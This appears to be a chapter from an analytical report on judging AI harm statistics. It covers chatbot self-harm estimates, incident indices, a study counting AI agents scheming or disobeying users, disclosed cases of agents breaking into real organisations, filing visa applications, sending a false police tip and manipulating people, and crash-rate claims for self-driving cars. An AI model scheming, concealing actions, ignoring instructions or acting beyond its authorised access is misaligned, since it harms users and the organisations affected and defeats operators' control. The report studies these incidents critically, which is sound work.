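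### Estimating harmful conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues agree that news stories are a poor guide to private harms, so they used other sources to estimate how many chatbot conversations involved an American user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also estimated in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who were in the United States, and scaled up to include other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. To get the number of relevant conversations, they applied an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate how many of these conversations were harmful, they assumed from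 OpenAI's published comparisons that its default model gave undesired responses in 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The drops follow the release of GPT-5 in August and an update to it in October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
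| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased by two thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell to 56% of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division inverted, as 3/1.7.) Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while harm per use falls.

They give that classification a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To get these weights, they drew many random values, allowing each harm total to be wrong by a factor of two and each conversation total by a factor of 1.5. With their inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws, but the method shifts weight to "unclassifiable" because the other draws leave the direction in doubt, so the 58.6% is not the probability that harm per conversation fell. The draws also treat harmful and relevant conversations as independent,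 although the researchers calculated the first from the second. If the 0.15% is too high, both totals are too high and the error cancels.

The share of undesired responses doesn't cancel. In this estimate, harm per conversation is an assumed 60% at first and an average of 33% afterward, so the whole improvement depends on OpenAI's scores. Those scores come from conversations that OpenAI describes as "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses", and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also counts any response that falls short of its guidelines as undesired, which probably includes many that neither encourage self-harm nor fail to discourage it. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore likely to be much too high.

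The trend could still be right. If hard conversations go wrong ten times as often as ordinary ones with every model, the totals shrink to 240,000 and 400,000 and the ratio is still 0.56. But the trend could be wrong if the test is harder for the old model than for the new one. Suppose two models each mishandle 5% of conversations, but different ones. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, though neither is better. Some of OpenAI's tests may come close to this. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly.

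OpenAI also estimated the improvement in real traffic, which allows a check. The table compares the August version of GPT-5 with the October one.

| Kind of conversation | Undesired responses on the test, August and October | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% and 3% | 94% | About 80% |
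| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |

The tests seem to exaggerate the improvement for the first two, but not for self-harm. Two other self-harm tests in the addendum show smaller falls, of 44% and 47%. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, including the ones from real traffic, but it seems fairly likely that the October update reduced bad answers about self-harm by about half.

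The evidence is much weaker for the earlier step, from 60% to 20% in August, which accounts for most of the fall in the yearly average. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o, the default before GPT-5, found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm. With the shares that Mengesha and colleagues used, the fall between the same two models is 87%. Substituting the clinicians' figure gives a harm per conversation in 2025 of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of its 2024 level, depending on how the August model compared with GPT-4o. The clinicians looked only at challenging conversations, and pairs of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable just 71% to 77% of the time.

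The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved exactly as much as ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT had two thirds of the conversations and the others stayed at 60%, the ratio would be 0.70 even with the original scores. Mengesha and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are also drawn to companion chatbots designed to agree with them.

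Harm per conversation probably fell for ChatGPT users in late 2025, but by less than the headline figure. The number of harmful conversations very probably rose, because use tripled and no plausible version of these scores implies a large enough fall in the rate to offset that.

### An index of incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, makes a broader attempt to adjust for use. It tries to construct an equivalent of road deaths per mile for the most advanced AI systems. Its incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. Its usage index averages five others, including ChatGPT's and Gemini's user numbers, the amount of text the models processed, and business spending on access to them. From 2023 to 2025, the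 incident index grew to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 19.6% of the 2023 level.

The four incident series measure different things. Lawsuit counts depend on which cases lawyers think they can win. Company disclosures include banned accounts and removed content, so a company that catches more abusers reports more "incidents". Trout and colleagues note that this would make the true decline steeper than the recorded one. But they also suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of failures as these become too ordinary to report, which would make the decline look steeper than it was. Such under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if the average probability of recording a failure fell to about a fifth of its 2023 level.

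The usage index can also overstate use. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they process far more text for the same question. This raises the index, although the user has only one additional opportunity to be harmed. The AI answers that Google attaches to ordinary searches also inflate its figures.

Trout and colleagues tested the result by recalculating it without each series in turn, and then without each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, so no single series is responsible for the result. But this test can't detect a bias that most of the series share, such as growing under-reporting. In the one version where the ratio didn't fall, the incident index contained only the company disclosures, and the ratio rose sharply. Much of that rise came from missing data for 2023.

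The most informative comparison in the report may be a simpler one that takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by about 12% in a year, whereas the composite index fell by an average of more than 50% per year. Most of the decline disappears when the incidents and the use come from the same product, although better detection could be hiding a larger improvement, as Trout and colleagues suggest.

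## Judging counts of AI agents acting against instructions

Journalists seldom report on an AI agent that deletes the wrong folder, so databases built from news stories hold few cases of agents acting against their users' instructions. Software developers do complain about such cases on X, often with a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used these posts to count incidents in *Scheming in the wild*. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that now keeps a running count, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The paper defines scheming as an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its user or developer doesn't share. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an order.

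### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The study covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and has four stages.

| Stage | What it keeps | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Posts that mention AI, contain a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 | |
| Screening | Posts that a cheap language model thinks might describe misbehaviour | 183,420 | 5.4% |
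| Scoring | Posts about real use, not experiments, that a stronger model scores at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Merging | Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The last stage matters because one story can produce many posts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about an agent that deleted a user's emails, so merging them removed 111 of the 197 duplicates.

The researchers also made some mistakes when merging posts. They split one group of five posts about a coding tool into five incidents, although by their own description one is a round-up and two are later reports of deletions already in the group. One of those deletions seems to be one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors have little effect on a total of 698 incidents, but they show that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them rather than when they happened.

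About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest passing score. A 5 means the post has clear evidence of disobedience or concealment and an ordinary error is the less likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. The model's agreement with their joint rating was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.70. That is a good result, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, whereas only about one in 200 screened posts passed. Genuine cases are so rare that if the model wrongly passed one screened post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 reports would be false. But if that error rate stayed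 constant, false reports would grow only as fast as the number of screened posts, so they would make the rise in incidents look smaller than it was.

### A rise of 4.9 times

Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured how incidents changed between the first 32 days of the study and the last 32, and compared that change with two other series from X.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
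| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Posts that mention AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

The rise is far too large to be chance. The other two series also make it unlikely that the rise came from X becoming busier or people becoming more annoyed with AI in general, since either change should have increased all three series by similar amounts. In a regression on the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After adjusting for both comparison series, the estimated growth is about 27% a month, so general talk about AI seems to account for some of the rise but not all of it.

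The comparison series work somewhat like negative controls, but they don't go through every filtering step that incidents do. An incident is counted only if someone runs an agent, notices what it did, captures the exchange and posts it. Under the scoring instructions, a post without a transcript scores zero, however alarming its claim. An angry post with a joke image can therefore add to the negative series but not to the incident count. If developers started routinely posting transcripts when an agent misbehaved, the number of incidents could double while the number of negative posts barely changed.

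The series also can't measure how much people used agents. Someone who complains about AI on X may have used only a chatbot, so complaints could grow by 1.3 times while agent use grew several times over. There is reason to expect such growth in agent use, since new coding models came out throughout the period and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, was released in November 2025.

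The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of use times the risk per use times the probability that an incident is recorded. Suppose agent use grew 2.5 times and users became twice as likely to post evidence. With no change in the agents' behaviour, 65 incidents would become 65 × 2.5 × 2 = 325, slightly more than the 319 in the study. The table gives the change in risk per use needed to produce the recorded rise under other assumptions.

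| Growth in agent use | Readiness to post unchanged | Readiness up 1.5 times | Readiness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 times | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 times | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even if the screened posts already measure how readily people post, dividing 4.9 by 1.7 still leaves a 2.9-fold rise. A near tripling of agent use over four months could account for all of it.

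Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede most of this. They list several possible causes: more capable models, wider adoption of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' propensities. They also say that their method can't reliably track propensity over time, because it has no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. At one point they write that incidents "are increasing sharply", though their data only show an increase in reports. The statement is probably true anyway, since more agents in use will produce more incidents even if each is as reliable as before. But showing that agents have become more inclined to disobey would require evidence about use and reporting that data from X can't provide.

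They expect the true number of incidents to be much higher than their count. Professional developers often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual has happened. This seems right, but undercounting doesn't affect the trend unless the share of incidents that go unreported changed over time.

Another difficulty is that many incidents may be malfunctions. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request or forgotten it. The researchers say it was hard to confirm that the more serious harms in their data came from scheming, and that limited ability could have caused the deleted databases and an outage. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it was scheming, because the reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

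The study better supports the more modest claim that behaviour previously seen mostly in experiments also happens in ordinary use. A few authentic transcripts are enough to show this, no matter how many others are missing.

### The July 2026 count

The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets in several countries, including The News International in *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), repeated that the count had nearly doubled. Atherton counted only 148 incidents of all kinds added to the AI Incident Database in May, June and July combined.

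June was an unusually low month to compare with, as the daily averages show.

| Period | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 10.0 |
| Earlier peak, March 2026 | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

July's rate was about the same as late winter's, and the record of 11.3 a day was only 8% above the March peak. The count had halved between March and June, and it would have been odd to conclude from this that agents had become twice as safe. If reporting habits or the news can cause a drop that large, they can presumably also make the count double in a month.

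July also brought heavy publicity. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced a break-in. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them took part, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes how Anthropic and then Meta soon announced unauthorised access by their own agents.

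Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the year's cases. They were also the people most likely to follow this news. A developer who ignored a disobedient agent in June might well have taken a screenshot of one in late July after seeing the news, which would be stimulated reporting.

The published totals allow a small check on the timing. The July total and the total for the 30 days to 7 August both include 9 to 31 July, so their difference means that the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July, assuming the observatory didn't revise its figures in between. If incidents in those eight days of July continued at June's rate, 9 to 31 July averaged about 11.5 incidents a day. That average would fit a jump either after the Hugging Face announcement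 or a week before it.

Daily counts would distinguish between these possibilities, because a rise that began before 16 July couldn't be a response to the announcement. The dates inside the transcripts would show how many of July's posts were about older events. The two comparison series for June and July would also be useful.

The observatory may already have a better control in the posts that the study's scoring model marked as showing only an ordinary error, such as an agent inventing a fact. These posts come from similar users and need a similar screenshot. If they also doubled in July, the likely reason is that people used agents more or became more willing to post in general. If they stayed flat, general use probably didn't double, but publicity could still have made people more willing to post about disobedience in particular. Someone would have to inspect random samples of agent sessions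 from both months to find out.

Eastern Eye also reports that a growing share of the observatory's incidents fall into its higher severity classes. The study's main score rose with the quality of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the behaviour. If the observatory still grades incidents this way, better screenshots could account for part of the increase.

One count of incidents can also add to another. The OECD's automated monitor filed the coverage of the July count as an AI incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. A rise in posts on X therefore added an entry to a database that people use to check whether incidents are rising. The entry's computer-generated explanation cites harms including "injury to persons via cyberattacks", which seems to come from the article's references to other events.

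### When incidents happened and when they became public

Delays are longer for incidents inside AI companies, since the company may be the only one able to see them. The table gives two dates for each of five cases from 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa applications and the false tip. The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report on it, and the dates of the other break-ins come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Știrile ProTV reports the early signs at OpenAI.

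| Developer | What happened | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models in security tests entered the systems of three real organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Anthropic | A model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website | May to August | October |
| OpenAI | Staff noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour in advanced agents | A few weeks before the July attack | Late August |
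| OpenAI | Agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic | A model sent a police department a false tip | July | October |

The trend changes completely depending on whether cases are assigned to the period when they began or the period when they became public. Each case is counted once here, and the early signs at OpenAI are counted in June.

| Counted by | April to June | July to September | October |
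|---|---|---|---|
| Date it began | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Date it became public | 0 | 3 | 2 |

AI companies disclosed no such incidents until July and then disclosed one after another, but three of the five had begun before anyone outside the companies heard of any of them. Five cases are too few to establish a trend either way, and the zero for October doesn't mean the problem had stopped. Anthropic took until late September to detect the false tip from July, so incidents from the autumn may still come to light.

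The disclosures probably aren't independent of one another either. A company that reads about a competitor's break-in has good reason to search its own logs, and Anthropic reported the visa applications together with several other unintended actions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology on 6 August 2026, already discussed a further case, in which an Anthropic agent tried to manipulate people during a test that the British institute had permitted. A cluster of disclosures like this may reflect how hard companies were looking as much as how often their agents misbehaved.

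### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports are also filtered, because the law sets a threshold for what must be reported. They don't depend on a company's goodwill or a developer's screenshot, but events below the threshold go unrecorded unless somebody volunteers them.

Few people would call the Hugging Face breach trivial, but California officials found that it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put the EU's reporting deadlines for serious incidents at 2 to 15 days. The breach could therefore be missing from California's mandatory reports but present in the EU's files. A company that truthfully says it has had no reportable incidents in California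 could have had several breaches of this kind.

The observatory's method would probably also miss the breach, because it happened during a test and the study discards experiments. The best-known agent incident of the year therefore falls outside both California's reporting rule and the study's definition of an incident. GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near-misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, the companies themselves, their victims and government testers.

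New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Any reports it produces will start from that date, so their absence in 2026 can't be used to estimate how many incidents occurred that year.

Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then assigned a defence official to design a process for doing so. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set, whether or not anyone outside the company was affected. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident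 but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The Hugging Face breach appears to fit that definition, as do the visa applications, none of which the government processed. But the definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. At first, the company will usually decide whether an attacker or the agent was responsible.

A broader definition will also raise the count. Suppose a company has 2 incidents that injure someone, 20 that only breach its controls, and 100 near-misses each year. If only injuries had to be reported, the count would be 2 a year. Adding control breaches would raise it to 22, and adding near-misses would raise it to 122. If the government moved from the narrowest rule to the broadest, reports would rise 61-fold with no change in the company's safety. Marking the reports that would have met the old threshold would allow a fair comparison, which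 here would show 2 a year before and after the change.

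## Judging crash-rate claims for automated driving

Self-driving car companies know how many miles their cars have driven, whereas nobody has a comparable count for AI agents. When a company publishes its mileage, anyone can calculate a crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers. But the crash records for self-driving cars and human drivers are filtered differently, and the difference is large enough to change which looks safer.

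### What companies must report since June 2025

The main American crash-reporting rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began.

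Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed. For automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly, again only for automated driving, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the automated car was the sole vehicle involved or hit something. They can therefore leave out a crash in which another driver lightly bumps the automated car from behind.

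Earlier versions of the order covered even trivial damage. The number of reports could therefore fall in mid-2025, and automated cars could appear to be the striking vehicle in a larger share of minor crashes, even if the crashes themselves had not changed.

| | Federal reports on automated driving | Police reports | Crashes a car detects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | The company, which risks fines | The people involved and the police | A threshold in the car's software |
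| Mildest crash included | Damage over $1,000, or less if the car hit something | Usually an injury or about $1,000 of damage, depending on the state | An airbag deployment or a sudden change in speed |
| Likely to be missing | Light bumps from other drivers | About half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries | Scrapes, and some collisions with pedestrians, who barely slow a car |

The shares of crashes missing from police reports come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS explains why similar $1,000 thresholds still don't produce similar records. Drivers may not report a crash because they want to protect their insurance premiums, while a company that fails to report one risks its business. Automated cars also carry expensive sensors, so a minor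 collision can cause more than $1,000 in damage.

The federal files need cleaning before anyone can count crashes in them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads with the system engaged. Companies also describe driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

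### How 1.25 becomes 0.5

Suppose a fleet reports every contact and has 2.5 crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the same places have 2.0 in police records. The fleet seems to crash 25% more often. But if 60% of human crashes go unreported, the true human rate is 2.0 / 0.4, or 5.0 per million miles, and the fleet crashes half as often as human drivers.

| Share of human crashes unreported | True human rate per million miles | Fleet's relative risk |
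|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 6.7 | 0.38 |

Adding 60% to the human rate is a tempting mistake. It gives 3.2 crashes per million miles and a relative risk of 0.78.

The right percentage is also uncertain. Waymo's safety site cites the same national study for two different shares of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Even a perfect correction would leave the two sides with different definitions of a crash. About 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported to the government changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and many human drivers wouldn't call such a contact a crash or mention it in a survey.

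### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

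Waymo's newer totals, published on 24 September 2026, cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June. They show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The company's figures through March, which cover 220.6 million miles, include the crash rates used to calculate such percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Adjusted for unreported human crashes? |
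|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% | Yes, for 32% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% | No |

Without the adjustment, the human injury rate falls to 3.91 × 0.68, or 2.66, and the reduction falls to 73%. The number of injury crashes prevented changes more, from 841 to about 510. Waymo claimed in its September post that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, because it calculated 841 fewer injury crashes and assumed at least one injured person in each. But 841 is better read as an estimate than as a minimum, particularly since Waymo concedes that the national 32% figure may not fit its cities and that a confidence interval for it is hard to calculate.

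Under-reporting by Waymo is unlikely to explain the result. If police records include 68% of human drivers' injury crashes, the result would disappear only if Waymo reported no more than about 18% of its own. Waymo would have to hide more than four in five injury crashes from a regulator that can fine it, even though other drivers, passengers and police knew about them.

The benchmark uses police records and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark varies greatly by location, with 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark can't account for time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

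### Independent checks and criticism

Waymo scales up the human injury figures, whereas IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger reduced the companies' crash figures in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They classed 22% as reportable or possibly reportable. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

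The 68% reduction is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone would allow anything from about 59% to 75%. It also depends on judgement about which crashes were reportable. Jang gave a language model written rules for the same task, and it classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If that share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would be about 60%. The companies write the crash accounts, which may leave things out. Jang found 112 crashes in which the structured data recorded an airbag deployment. In 20 of them, the account didn't mention the deployment and the model classed the crash as not reportable.

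The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most, so both could be right. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but based on very few miles.

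Critics have pointed out that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Jang examined crashes involving at least a minor visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and found that someone was hurt in 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, 14% of those without, and 28% of all driverless crashes. If every car had carried passengers and 44% of all the crashes had hurt someone, Waymo's injury count might be about 1.6 times as high, and the 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 72%. This estimate is rough, partly because injury is one of the criteria for including a crash in Jang's sample.

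Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag reply is convincing because airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. Empty cars may therefore inflate the injury result, but they don't account for most of it.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to compare its service with the traffic already on the road, which is a reasonable comparison but not the only one. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used a stricter standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the study's results over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven cars and 90% less frequent than for the latest models. Liability claims are also filtered,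 because they mostly follow crashes for which the insured side may be to blame, but they don't depend on anyone calling the police.

Professional drivers would be a harder benchmark to beat. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used ride-hailing records from San Francisco and found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. These rates are nearly the same, but Waymo's is based on 14 crashes in under a million miles and could plausibly be from 8 to 24 per million. Cruise's rate in its driverless pilot was 58.6, so one company's results are a poor guide to another's.

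Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still consider Waymo's data incomplete. IIHS also wants better federal data, because its researchers can't keep reading every account by hand as fleets grow. The results so far apply to mapped city streets, and Waymo has too few freeway miles to publish a separate comparison for freeways.

### Tesla's safety figures

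Most Teslas with automated features need a human to supervise them, so Tesla's figures measure the driver and the system together. If the driver takes over and avoids a crash, the figures don't count that against the system.

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag. In the last quarter of 2023, it recorded one crash per 5.39 million miles with its Autopilot system in use, compared with a national average of one per 670,000 miles. This made Autopilot appear eight times safer. But Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure included milder ones. Airbags deploy in about 18% of crashes that police record. Applying that share to the national average gives one such crash per 3.7 million miles, which reduces Autopilot's advantage from a factor of eight to about 1.4.

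Drivers also used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and three on other roads, and a system changes neither rate. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on freeways, its crash rate is 1.2 per million miles. If only 30% of the miles driven without it are on freeways, the rate for those miles is 2.4 per million, so the system appears to halve crashes even though it has no effect. When Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, reanalysed Tesla's early Autopilot figures to account for road type and driver age, most or all of the apparent advantage disappeared.

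In November 2025, Tesla began reporting Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, separately from Autopilot and distinguishing major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, from minor ones. Under the federal rule that Tesla cites for its definitions, a change in speed of about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds triggers a crash recording. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before impact, compared with 30 seconds under the federal order.

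Drivers using FSD had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles by early 2026, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many crashes, chance is unimportant and the comparison matters. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives less favorable figures from the November release, with one major collision per 2.9 million miles with FSD and one per 505,000 miles for the average driver. These figures probably cover driving off the highway, since they fit Tesla's claim of five times fewer collisions there.

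Separating the roads answers part of the earlier criticism, but the choice of cars and drivers remains a problem. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average American car in the comparison is more than 12 years old, so it lacks many safety features of a new Tesla. Tesla also publishes figures for its own cars driven manually with those features on. This is a better comparison because the cars and the crash detection are the same, but drivers still choose when to use FSD.

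Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting, including unreported human crashes, could push the national average up or down. Goodall told The Verge that the new figures looked fairly good on the surface, but that he had little faith in them because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office questioned whether Tesla had rigorous data for claims such as "85% less crashes".

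Tesla's critics can make the same kind of mistake. Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had one crash per 55,000 miles up to November 2025. It compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for American drivers and concluded that the robotaxis crashed nine times as often. It then allowed for unreported crashes, which raised the human rate to one crash per 200,000 miles.

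National statistics and robotaxi fleet totals also count crashes differently. When two human drivers collide, national statistics count one crash, although two drivers have crashed. When a robotaxi collides with a human driver, its fleet's total rises by a full crash. Waymo's site gives the national figures for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes, 10.5 million vehicles in those crashes and 3.2 trillion miles driven, so a vehicle was in a police-reported crash about once per 304,000 miles.

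| Human figure used | Miles per crash | Robotaxis' relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 9 |
| The same, with unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.6 |
| Crashed vehicles, with unreported crashes | 122,000 | 2.2 |

The last figure is based on only about nine robotaxi crashes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.2. The robotaxis probably did worse than average drivers, even with safety monitors on board, but the evidence never supported the "nine times" claim. The reported severity of individual crashes was also provisional. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla changed its account of a July 2025 crash from property damage only to one that sent someone to hospital.

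### A study in which every record is a crash

Researchers can compare crashes without mileage data, but the comparison then doesn't measure crash rates. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, mainly in California between 2016 and 2022. The odds ratios were 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.98 for turning, but they favoured the automated vehicles in most other situations.

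Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, a press release from the publisher, reported that autonomous vehicles "were involved in fewer accidents" in most scenarios. Some coverage also took the 5.25 to mean that automated vehicles are five times as dangerous at dusk. Neither reading follows. The odds ratio compares how crashes divide between dusk and other times, so it depends on the following:

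odds ratio = (relative risk at dusk / relative risk at other times) × difference in when the vehicles drive × selection factor.

In this invented example, automated cars as a group and human-driven cars as a group each drive 10 million miles at dawn or dusk and 90 million at other times, and every crash is recorded.

| | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Crashes at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | 50 | 90 |
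| Human drivers | 100 | 900 |

The odds ratio is (50 × 900) / (90 × 100), or 5, even though the automated cars have half as many crashes at dawn and dusk. As in the severity trap, the ratio is high because they have 90% fewer crashes at other times. It could also be 5 if the two groups were equally safe but the automated cars did much more of their driving at dawn and dusk.

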